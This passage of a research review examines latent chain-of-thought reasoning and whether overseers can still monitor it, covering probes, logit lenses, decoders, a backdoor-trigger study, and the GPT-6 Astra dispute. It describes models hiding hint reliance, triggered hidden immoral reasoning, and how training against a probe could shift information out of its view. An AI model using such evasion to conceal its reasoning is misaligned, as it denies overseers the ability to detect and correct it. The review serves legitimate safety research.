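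The proof also assumes that exactly one of the two candidates is reachable, that every place has its own token, and that all token embeddings are at right angles to one another. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the last assumption requires vectors at least 131,072 numbers long, which is 32 times the 4,096 in the model from the earlier examples. Real embeddings are only roughly at right angles, so the places in a mixture interfere with each other.

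Zhu and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers from scratch on ProsQA questions that needed three or four steps. Coconut got nearly all of them right, while written reasoning and direct answers each got about 75%. Guessing would get 50%. A 12-layer model with written reasoning reached 83%. Although the training data showed only one path for each question, the Coconut vectors were closer to the embeddings of reachable places than to those of unreachable ones, which matches the theory. However, their main comparison leaves out staged training without vectors, which did nearly as well as Coconut in Hao's larger model. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the search inside the vectors.

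### How many alternatives fit in a vector

Gozeten and colleagues study a puzzle in which committing early can rule out the best answer. The model gets a list of numbers and has to put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. If a model starts by writing +2, the best total it can still reach is 5. A mixture can hold the running totals +2 and −2 after the first number, then −3, −1, 1 and 3 after the second, and leave the choice until the end.

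A one-layer transformer can provably solve this puzzle in few steps with soft tokens, but the construction needs a very wide vector. The part that stores the totals has $2^{n+1}$ entries for $n$ numbers, because the number of possible totals doubles with each added number. Twenty numbers would need about two million entries.

A more general bound gives the width $d$ needed to reliably recover $B$ alternatives out of $v$ possible ones:

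$$d \gtrsim B \log_2 (v/B),$$

up to a constant factor. If we ignore the constant, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 131,072 give $B = 512$, since $512 \times \log_2 256 = 4{,}096$. So a vector might hold a few hundred alternatives, which is a lot, but far from every possible plan.

The experiments show the same limit on a small scale. Gozeten and colleagues trained small transformers on puzzles with four numbers, which have 16 combinations of signs, and varied how many of these combinations the training mixtures included.

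| Combinations in the mixture | 16-number vectors | 24-number vectors | 32-number vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (written reasoning) | 55.5% | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 55.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

Following all 16 combinations was no better than following one in the narrowest model, but mixtures helped a lot in the wider models. Part of that gain may come from better training data, because a search program supplied several combinations for each mixture, while the model that reasoned in tokens was trained on only one.

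Gozeten and colleagues also prove that averaging $K$ sampled tokens can estimate the distribution of answers about as well as $K$ separate written chains. They assume that the next step depends only on the last input, and that a mixture of two tokens leads to the same mixture of their next steps. For example, if "16" leads to "23" and "14" leads to "21", then an equal mixture of "16" and "14" must lead to an equal mixture of "23" and "21". These assumptions work for the signs puzzle, where the branches never need to interact. They are much less realistic for writing a proof or a computer program, where the next step depends on the details of everything before it.

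### Where sampled text does better

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the argument from graphs to any calculation that can be split into small operations. A model reasoning in text can do one operation per token, so the length of its text grows with the number of operations. A wide enough latent model can do all the operations that are ready in a single step, so its number of steps grows with the depth of the calculation, meaning the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. A thousand instructions in the cups problem would therefore take roughly ten latent steps instead of a thousand written ones.

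With $\log^k n$ latent steps, a model can solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$, where circuit depth, unlike in TC⁰, can grow in proportion to $\log^k n$. With the same number of written steps, it can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$. The latent model is therefore strictly more powerful for that number of steps if the two classes differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

Xu and Sato tested this with looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut.

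| Task | Looped model | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps |
| Finding whether two points in a graph connect | 99.0% with 8 loops | 100% with 64 steps |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7% with 8 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

Looping saves many steps, but on two of the four tasks written reasoning was more accurate when it had enough steps. Each loop also takes more computation than a token, because in Xu and Sato's setup it recomputes the hidden states of the whole sequence. They argue that a loop and a token still take about the same time on modern chips, since part of the chip is often unused while the model's cache is loaded to generate the next token.

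Written reasoning has a theoretical advantage too, because sampling tokens introduces randomness, which can help with counting problems. Suppose you want to count the true/false settings of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that satisfy "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$)". You could check all 16 settings, but with 100 variables there would be too many, so you could try random settings instead. If 9 of 20 random settings of the four variables work, you would estimate 16 × 9/20 = 7.2, close to the true count of 7. A refined version of this method gives reliable estimates for long formulas of this type.

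A model that samples its reasoning can run a randomized method in text. Coconut and looped models can't, because they compute deterministically between output tokens. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can handle some counting problems that latent reasoning can't handle in a polynomial number of steps. The proof relies on the unproven assumption that randomness helps with such problems. In an experiment on generating random graph colorings, the model that reasoned in text spread its outputs fairly evenly over the valid colorings, while the looped model kept repeating a smaller set.

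This advantage comes from randomness, and sampling tokens is only one way to introduce it. Developers could also add random noise to the vectors, as Gozeten and colleagues do in a version of their method that draws the mixture's weights at random.

### Accuracy on the same base model

Researchers test whether vectors help in practice by training the same base model both ways. In the next table, the results for grade-school problems come from Wei's group, and those for MATH, a harder set of competition problems, come from *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026). The last two columns count written tokens and latent steps.

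| Base model | Problems | Written | Latent | Tokens, written | Steps, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Grade-school | 42.7% | 44.8% | 28 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Grade-school | 58.4% | 56.1% | 25 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Grade-school | 71.5% | 62.3% | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grade-school | 71.7% | 64.1% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH | 23.8% | 9.9% | 350 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 52.8% | 14.5% | 547 | 10 |

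(The grade-school rows use SIM-CoT, on top of Coconut for GPT-2 and CODI for the others, and their counts include the few tokens of the answer. The MATH rows use CODI.)

On short problems, latent reasoning comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning and takes fewer steps. Shen and colleagues found that CODI was about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning, or 5.9 times as fast when the written reasoning used full sentences. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% accuracy with SIM-CoT and 62.6% with written reasoning.

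These tests overstate the benefits of latent reasoning. The written versions in the grade-school rows learned from expressions such as "8 × 2 = 16", with all the words removed, so there wasn't much to compress. Yerram and colleagues also found that more than half of the training problems share just 100 structures. When they tested CODI on structures it hadn't seen, its accuracy dropped to 27% on three-step problems and 14% on four-step problems.

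On MATH, where the models learned from realistic written solutions of several hundred tokens, latent accuracy was less than half of written accuracy for Llama and less than a third for Qwen. Adding latent steps alone didn't close the gap, at least with current training methods and models this small. When the number of vectors was raised from ten to 20, Qwen's accuracy fell to 13.0%. Yerram and colleagues' own method, C-MTP, which compresses every two tokens into one vector, used about 272 vectors per problem and scored 14.2%.

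The largest base model in these direct comparisons has 8 billion parameters, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both Coconut and CODI on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Both are far smaller than frontier models, so the results can't rule out that latent reasoning improves with scale, though the gap on grade-school problems was wider in the two larger Llama models than in the smallest. Looped models have been scaled further, since GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one. But a looped model can keep its written chain of thought, so its success is little evidence of whether vectors could replace one.

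### Why discrete steps can help performance

Written reasoning may stay accurate better on long problems partly because tokens are discrete. If a network represents the result of 8 × 2 as 16.2 and writes the token "16", the next pass starts from the exact value. If it passes on the vector instead, the error of 0.2 carries over to the next step. Five such errors in the same direction add up to a whole unit, and the answer is wrong. Rounding helps as long as most errors are small, but it can make a larger error worse. A network that computes 15.4 instead of 16 will write "15", which turns an error of 0.6 into an error of 1.

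The evidence for this is indirect. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced the digits of intermediate results with single latent tokens. Models kept most of their accuracy on multiplication, but did worse on problems where a latent token had to store larger numbers. In C-MTP, the share of valid expressions started high and declined toward the end of the chain, most steeply when each vector compressed four tokens. The model usually produced the right words but dropped signs or changed numbers, and later steps built on these mistakes. On commonsense questions, where exact symbols matter less, longer spans did not cause as severe a decline.

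C-MTP isn't a clean test of rounding, though, because it averages the embeddings of the tokens it draws, and its mistakes may come from the averaging. If each digit is a separate token, "16" and "61" have the same average. Written chains can accumulate errors too, since one wrong token becomes part of the input to everything that follows. This is why Gozeten and colleagues want models to delay their choices. To isolate the effect of rounding, researchers would have to add it to an otherwise unchanged latent model and compare errors over long chains.

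Another advantage of tokens is that pretraining teaches a network to take their embeddings as input, while a top hidden state can be quite different from any of them. CODI passes each hidden state through a small extra network before feeding it back. When Coconut collapsed in Wei's experiments, its vectors had drifted away from the region where the token embeddings lie. SIM-CoT prevented the collapse by training each vector to predict the words of a written step. C-MTP, which builds its vectors from token embeddings and learns to predict tokens, needed about 5 passes through the training data, while an older method that predicts the vectors directly needed about 50.

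These results suggest that latent reasoning currently works best when training ties it closely to text. They don't prove that distance from the embeddings causes the failures, because SIM-CoT and C-MTP also give the model more detailed guidance about each step. Training on text is also more efficient. If the written solution is known in advance, a network can learn from all of its tokens in a single pass, whereas Coconut needs $n + 1$ sequential passes to train on a chain of $n$ vectors.

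Sampling also matters for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method, described earlier, learns from the differences between 16 answers to the same question. A deterministic latent model computes the same chain all 16 times, so only the final answer can vary. If all 16 answers are the same, each one's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A hidden state also has no list of options whose probabilities training could raise or lower. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) addresses part of this problem by sampling different latent thoughts and judging each one by the average reward of several answers generated from it.

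Gozeten and colleagues restore sampling by drawing $K$ tokens at each step and averaging them. They applied reinforcement learning to a model that had been trained on written reasoning for the signs puzzle and had an accuracy of 39.8%. Accuracy rose to 49.0% with one token per step, 52.6% with three and 49.7% with six. In a preliminary test on grade-school maths with a 600-million-parameter model, averaging several tokens also beat drawing one and made the responses shorter. So a model can explore without committing to a single token at each step, though ordinary sampling with one token produced most of the gain on the puzzle.

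Reinforcement learning also made the mixtures more concentrated. In the three-token version, the entropy of the model's first step fell from 0.37 to 0.06, so nearly all the probability was on one token, even though the model could have spread it across several.

Two of these three advantages don't depend on human language. The 64 invented symbols that Ramji and colleagues used for reasoning are also discrete, so they allow rounding and sampling too. Only closeness to pretraining data gives developers a performance reason to keep human language, and that reason gets weaker if they train a model long enough on another kind of reasoning.

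## Reading latent reasoning without text

A latent chain of thought leaves no transcript, but anyone who runs the model can still record its vectors. Researchers have three main ways to read them. They can project a vector onto the vocabulary, train a second model to turn it into text, or train a classifier to detect a particular property. All three require access to hidden states, which an outside overseer often lacks.

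### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, uses the hidden state from any layer to score the vocabulary, as if the model had to choose its next token there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B". "C" enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and becomes the top candidate at the last layer.

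This method needs no training data, but it assumes that the hidden state is in the format the output layer uses. Suppose the output layer maps the direction (1, 0) to "16" and (0, 1) to "14", but a middle layer stores 16 as (0, 1). The lens would then return "14". A tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, which here would swap the two directions. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the plain lens decoded middle layers with about 5% to 8% accuracy, and a learned lens with 30% to 36%.

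Coconut and CODI take their latent vectors from the top layer, so the format is less of a problem. In looped models, whether the format is a problem depends on training. Wang and Reid studied Ouro, which was trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). At the ends of the first three loops, the logit lens's top prediction matched the model's final output up to 92% of the time. One layer before the end of the last loop, it matched only 71% of the time.

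They also used a lens that measures how small changes in one hidden state affect a later one, averaged over many texts. When they measured effects from Ouro's early loops on the final output, the lens showed only punctuation. When they measured effects on the end of each loop instead, it showed meaningful content from the second loop on. For example, given a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it showed "Italy", a word that isn't in the prompt. So an empty readout may just mean that the lens doesn't reach that far.

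### Trained decoders and probes

SIM-CoT includes a decoder, the second language model used in its training. Such a decoder can produce whole reasoning steps, while the logit lens gives only single tokens, but it has to be trained on pairs of vectors and written steps. It can also produce fluent text that the vector doesn't support. For example, the decoder that Chang and colleagues built for learned symbols changed meters to miles.

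*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tests a decoder in two ways. The first test checks whether the decoded text contains every intermediate result in the right order, which it did for about half of the questions. The second uses pairs of questions that differ in one intermediate value, which gives better evidence than plausible wording does. If the decoder is reading the vectors, its text should change to the new value and the model's answer should follow. The text usually changed to the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than it did for the other latent models tested.

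An activation probe doesn't translate anything. In its simplest form, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The output might be the probability that the model is cheating.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons. *Inside the Loop* (2026) fits a second probe to shuffled labels and subtracts its accuracy from the first one's. If the first probe identifies one of ten values with 92% accuracy and the second gets 10%, the difference is 0.82. This rules out success that comes only from the probe's flexibility or from how common each label is, but not success that comes from something correlated with the label. If every cheating run in the training data involved spreadsheets, the first probe might detect spreadsheets instead of cheating, and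 the second would still score near chance.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's own output layer | Likely tokens | The hidden state may be in another format |
| Trained decoder | Vectors paired with written steps | Text | It can invent fluent details |
| Activation probe | Labelled examples of one property | A probability | It can learn a clue that merely accompanies the property |

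All three can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore pairs its logit lens measurements with interventions, in which researchers change a hidden state and check whether the model's behavior changes too.

### One base model with and without written reasoning

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared these methods directly with reading text. They used four versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in vectors with CODI and SIM-CoT. The tasks were grade-school maths and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

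The monitors had to detect whether the model relied on a hint. In the hinted version of each question, the user suggested an answer and asked what the model thought. A run counted as hint reliance if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The suggested answer was always correct. Wrong suggestions would have made the test too easy, because the model would rarely reach the same wrong answer by itself and a monitor could infer reliance from the match alone.

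The original models didn't use hints consistently. CODI's accuracy in maths fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the question contained the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models to exploit hints, and saved versions during training that relied on them to different degrees. By the end, every model got more than 93% of hinted questions right, and accuracy without hints had hardly changed.

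They report each monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random hint-reliant run than to a random run without hint reliance. Suppose a monitor scores two hint-reliant runs at 0.9 and 0.4, and two other runs at 0.6 and 0.2. The hint-reliant run scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the monitor's AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the score on questions from the monitor's training dataset, and the second is the score on a different dataset of the same kind. The first number is the published second score minus the published change, so it may be off by 0.01. The text monitors are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples, and they receive the hinted question, the answer, and whatever else the table lists. The probes take the hidden states at the answer as input.

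| Model | Monitor | Maths | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Text, answer only | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Probe | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Text, with reasoning | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Text, answer only | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| CODI | Text, with logit lens | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
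| CODI | Probe | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Text, answer only | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Text, with logit lens | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Text, with decoder | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Written reasoning helped reveal hint reliance in maths because it often visibly contradicted the answer. In one example, the model calculates 80 in its last step and then answers 60. The answer contradicted the last step in 79% of the runs with hint reliance and in 4% of the others. On the everyday questions, the comparable mismatch was reasoning that never mentioned the chosen option, which occurred in 26% and 7% of runs, respectively. It's easy to write a plausible sentence supporting almost any everyday answer. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's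 score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The logit lens closed most of the gap in maths, where the vectors often produced numbers from the calculation. On the everyday questions, CODI's most common tokens were words like "typically" and "especially". SIM-CoT's decoder did even worse. When asked where the US keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model correctly chose Fort Knox, but the decoder repeated variations of "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". The decoder produced the same sentence for a question about snakes.

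Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and the monitor's access than on whether the reasoning was written. The scores on familiar data fit that conclusion, but the model with no reasoning makes them harder to interpret. Its probe scored 0.91 and 0.94, as high as any other, so a monitor can detect hint-following without reading any reasoning. Following a hint takes one pass, so the test provides little evidence about misbehavior that takes many steps to plan, where written reasoning should help a monitor most.

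The monitors also differ in how much they need labels. An off-the-shelf language model given instructions but no labelled examples scored 0.88 on the written maths reasoning. The only monitor of the latent models that didn't need labels, a rule that flagged every answer matching the hint, scored about 0.62. The latent monitors also transferred worse to new everyday questions. SIM-CoT's probe fell to 0.53, almost the same as guessing.

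The comparison covers one small model, two latent methods and one type of hint. The researchers also trained the model to rely on the hint, and a model that came to rely on it in some other way might leave fewer contradictions in its maths.

### Whether the model uses its latent steps

Reading latent vectors reveals a model's reasoning only if the reasoning happens in them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by making two latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI, stop reasoning early and answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models reached their final answer after at most 4% of their latent steps on average, which usually meant none. Models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On grade-school maths, the latent models needed 23% to 69%.

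Because stopping a model early can put it in a situation it wasn't trained for, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained individual models to answer in three modes, using a method from Cywiński and colleagues (2025). All three modes benefit from the same training data.

| Model | Task | No reasoning | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | ProsQA (logic) | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | Maths | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
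| CODI, GPT-2 | Maths | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | Maths | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

The vectors clearly helped in only one of these rows. Cywiński and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9 percentage points for CODI on Llama, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4, so the benefit seems to depend on details of training. Even the larger gain is far below the 24.7 points that CODI's developers reported when they compared it with a separately trained model.

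*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) removed all the vectors from separately trained models. Coconut's accuracy barely changed on logic puzzles, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% in maths. The drop in maths probably overstates how much the vectors contribute, because the model never learned to answer without them. A variant that sometimes returned to other training stages scored higher in maths without its vectors (39.1%) than with them (30.8%), perhaps because it could write out the steps instead.

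In another test, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between different multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports that, with Llama 3 8B, Coconut's accuracy was 60.9% before its latent vectors were swapped and 61.0% after. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The other three models showed the same pattern, and in one of them swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 23.7%.

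Zhang and colleagues call latent tokens placeholders, but their test doesn't show that this is true of latent reasoning in general. They taught the models latent reasoning on logic puzzles much like those where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors unnecessary, then tested them on questions that often depend more on knowledge than on long calculations.

Vectors can also resemble reasoning without affecting the answer much. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear map could largely recover the hidden states of written steps from latent vectors, and they describe the vectors as faithful encodings of reasoning. Yet removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, while small edits designed to favor the correct answer changed more than 20%. So a vector can influence an answer even when the model would usually reach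 the same answer without it.

This is why a latent step that the model doesn't use is poor evidence either way. If a lens shows a neat chain of steps in it, the model may still have reached its answer by another route, for example while reading the question. If the lens shows nonsense, that may be because the model never needed the vector, and vectors it does use could be much clearer. SIM-CoT's sentences about vacations may be an example, since earlier studies had found that models didn't need latent steps for such questions.

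Some of the best-known evidence for latent search has this problem. Hao and colleagues, and later Zhu and colleagues, took the probabilities in Coconut's vectors as a sign that it explores several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained in the same stages but given fixed pause tokens instead of its own hidden states. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* reports that Coconut reaches 96.6% accuracy with no latent tokens, because it learns to extract the answer directly from the question.

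### Recovering the steps in maths

For maths, where latent steps are sometimes needed, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the known solution appears in the vectors. In one question, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut's first vector has 3 and 10 among its top tokens, and the second has 30. The fourth has 5 and 8, the fifth has 40, and the seventh has the total, 70.

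A computer search looked for such chains among the ten most likely tokens of each vector. It found a correct solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, so it wasn't just finding patterns everywhere. However, the high rates come from a search that could also take numbers from the question. When it couldn't, the rate was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 but only 8% to 17% for the other three models, whose vectors mostly contain results rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

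An overseer usually won't know the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method proposes a calculation for each vector and tests it by changing the question. If Carmen solves four crosswords instead of three, the number decoded from the second vector should change from 30 to 40. They made three such changes for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a full chain in 93% of correct answers when at least one of the three changes had to give the predicted result, and in 67% when all three had to. They tested it on 460 problems chosen because no number appeared twice and every number was a single token.

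CODI seems to use its vectors in a similar way. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues found that on three-step problems its third and fifth vectors store the two intermediate results. They then replaced those vectors and confirmed that the answer depends on them. But *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found all the intermediate values only for problems with one or two steps. With more steps, the middle values were missing.

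### Probing for hidden intentions

To test a probe for bad intentions, researchers have to build models whose intentions they know, because there is no correct answer to check the probe against, as there is in arithmetic. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a GPT-2 model to reason in vectors about 12,000 everyday moral situations, and gave it two triggers. The first was meant to start immoral reasoning but leave the output acceptable. The second had no effect alone, but together with the first it produced immoral output.

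The model behaved as intended, giving moral answers 94% of the time with no trigger, 92% with only the first, 94% with only the second and 12% with both. Ramjee trained a probe at each latent vector to distinguish cases with both triggers from cases with only the second, where the outputs differ. He then tested whether the probes could distinguish cases with only the first trigger from cases with none, where the outputs look nearly the same. The AUROC was 0.951 at the first vector and fell steadily to 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it, so monitors should look at early vectors.

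The probe may partly be detecting the first trigger itself, which would be a simpler explanation, since only one side of each comparison contains that trigger. A trace of the trigger would probably also fade over six steps. Researchers could test this by training several different triggers to start the same immoral reasoning, then trying the probe on a trigger left out of its training and on a harmless trigger that changes nothing. For now, the result shows that a probe can find a difference in hidden states that the output doesn't reveal, but not that it would recognize immoral reasoning that arose without a trigger.

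### Could latent reasoning be easier to oversee?

Some people argue that latent reasoning could make oversight easier. They worry that training will make written reasoning unreliable anyway. A latent model packs a whole step into one vector, which an interpreter could study without piecing together a garbled sentence whose tokens all influence one another. Rewards for polite or harmless output might also distort latent reasoning less, because latent vectors are so different from output tokens. A good decoder might even recover information from the vector that the model would have left out of its text.

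The results in maths give some support to the idea of one thought per vector, since a single vector can hold "40" where a written solution would need a whole expression. But in Carmen's problem, the inputs to a calculation and its result were in different vectors, so even a single multiplication was spread across more than one. Later positions can also attend to earlier latent vectors, just as they can to earlier tokens. And if latent models achieve their main theoretical advantage, one vector will hold many alternatives at once, which would make it harder to say what the thought is.

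Another difficulty is that most of the successful decoding comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters doing short sums. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to a Llama model about ten times as large, the share of Coconut's correct answers with a verified chain fell by up to 49 percentage points. For CODI, the share changed by no more than 8 points, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. Sums also have clear intermediate numbers to look for, whereas a plan to mislead a user has no agreed list of steps, so a researcher couldn't easily tell whether a decoder had found them.

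Current latent reasoning models such as Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT are also readable because they learned from written solutions. *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI* found that a tuned lens trained on ordinary text tokens read CODI's vectors better than one trained on the vectors themselves, which suggests that the vectors stay close to the representations of text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that current methods for reading them may fail on models with a weaker natural-language prior, such as ones that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Such a model would also have no written version of its reasoning from which to build a dictionary.

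Probes don't need a dictionary, but like an alarm based on learned codes, they need known examples of the behavior they are meant to detect. The rarest and most harmful behavior has the fewest examples.

Training a model against a probe could also defeat the probe. Suppose a probe uses $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$, and the model's hidden state when it plans to cheat is (3, 0). The probe computes $3 - 1 = 2$, which gives a probability of 0.88. If developers penalize the model whenever the probe flags cheating, training could move the same information to the second number, making the state (0, 3). The probe then computes −1, or a probability of 0.27, although the plan is unchanged. A linear probe measures only one direction, so in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the information could move to any of 4,095 others.

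Ferreira and colleagues cite work showing that models trained against a probe can learn to evade it, and that training against a monitor can also make written reasoning misleading. They leave open whether probes could still detect reliance on hints in latent states under reinforcement learning. Even if nobody trains against the probe, later training can accidentally move the information it reads. When written reasoning drifts, a reader may notice odd wording, as people did with "marinade" in o3's reasoning. An outdated probe still returns ordinary-looking probabilities, so overseers would have to keep testing it on new examples with known labels.

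## Choices that preserve or weaken oversight of reasoning

Probes can go out of date without warning, so developers still rely heavily on written reasoning. Their own decisions about architecture and training partly determine how long they can do so, and outsiders can judge those decisions only if companies disclose them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off a public dispute about these issues.

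### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, the technique behind looped transformers. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

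Most of the critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Several told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Greenblatt thought that Astra probably used only limited recurrence, and that the main danger was what OpenAI might do next.

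Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that confused reporting could start a race toward models nobody can monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the story very bad if true. After Pachocki's reply, he said it was great news that the increase in depth seemed minor, but he urged companies to go no further.

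The claims in this dispute rest on very different evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's published tests |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without a calculation |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; Pachocki didn't deny it |
| The architecture didn't cause the drop in monitorability | Statements by OpenAI staff |

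OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on data and training but doesn't describe the architecture. Kahn and Mowshowitz both write that OpenAI limited its use of looping, which would confirm that OpenAI uses it, but the statements they quote are about depth. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that no leading company had yet trained a recurrent model at the frontier, though he may have meant a model that carries hidden states from one token to the next, which a looped transformer normally doesn't do.

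The factor-of-two figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. The LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* objects that Pachocki didn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer. If Astra's loops shared space in the cache, a small depth per token could still add up to a long opaque path over a whole answer.

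The post describes a test that gave Astra long lists of small calculations, such as "b = b - d" followed by "d = a + 1", and asked for the final value of one variable without any written reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra handled about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model. Astra sometimes guessed the result through statistical shortcuts, and its lead shrank to about a factor of three in new versions of the test that blocked the most obvious ones.

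If Pachocki's figure is correct, the test shows that a modest difference in depth can accompany a large difference in unwritten reasoning. It doesn't show that Astra shares its cache or even loops, because training can greatly change how effectively a model uses its layers, as He and colleagues found with small transformers.

### Loops compared with layers

A looped model isn't necessarily harder to monitor than a deeper one. Redwood Research gives the example of replacing a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice. Both apply 120 layers before each token, so they have about the same opaque serial depth, and both still have to write out reasoning that is too long to fit in those layers. The looped model may even be slightly more limited, because its second round reuses the first round's weights. If so, a few loops should worry us no more than the extra layers developers would otherwise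 add.

But developers can add loops much more easily than layers. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, Redwood's rule of thumb gives a depth of 82 per layer, so both models have a depth of 9,840. A company would have to train a network with 1,200 layers to make the ordinary model ten times as deep, but it could do the same to the looped model by keeping the weights and raising the number of loops from two to 20. That would give a depth of 98,400, far above Redwood's ceiling of 17,000 for today's open-source models.

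The extra loops might not help. A model may need further training to use them, and nobody outside the companies knows whether a frontier model would keep improving after the first few. But smaller models give some reason to take seriously the possibility that extra loops would help. Huginn's developers trained it with an average of 32 loops and could run it with 64.

Companies have commercial reasons to try hidden reasoning. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, because it leaves no text on which they can train their own models.

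Even doubling a model's depth by looping may matter, since Redwood estimates that this would equal years of depth growth in ordinary models. Redwood considers it unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with the architecture contributing significantly. Korbak instead attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence. He also found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI could help settle the question by testing models that differ only in their number of loops and publishing the results.

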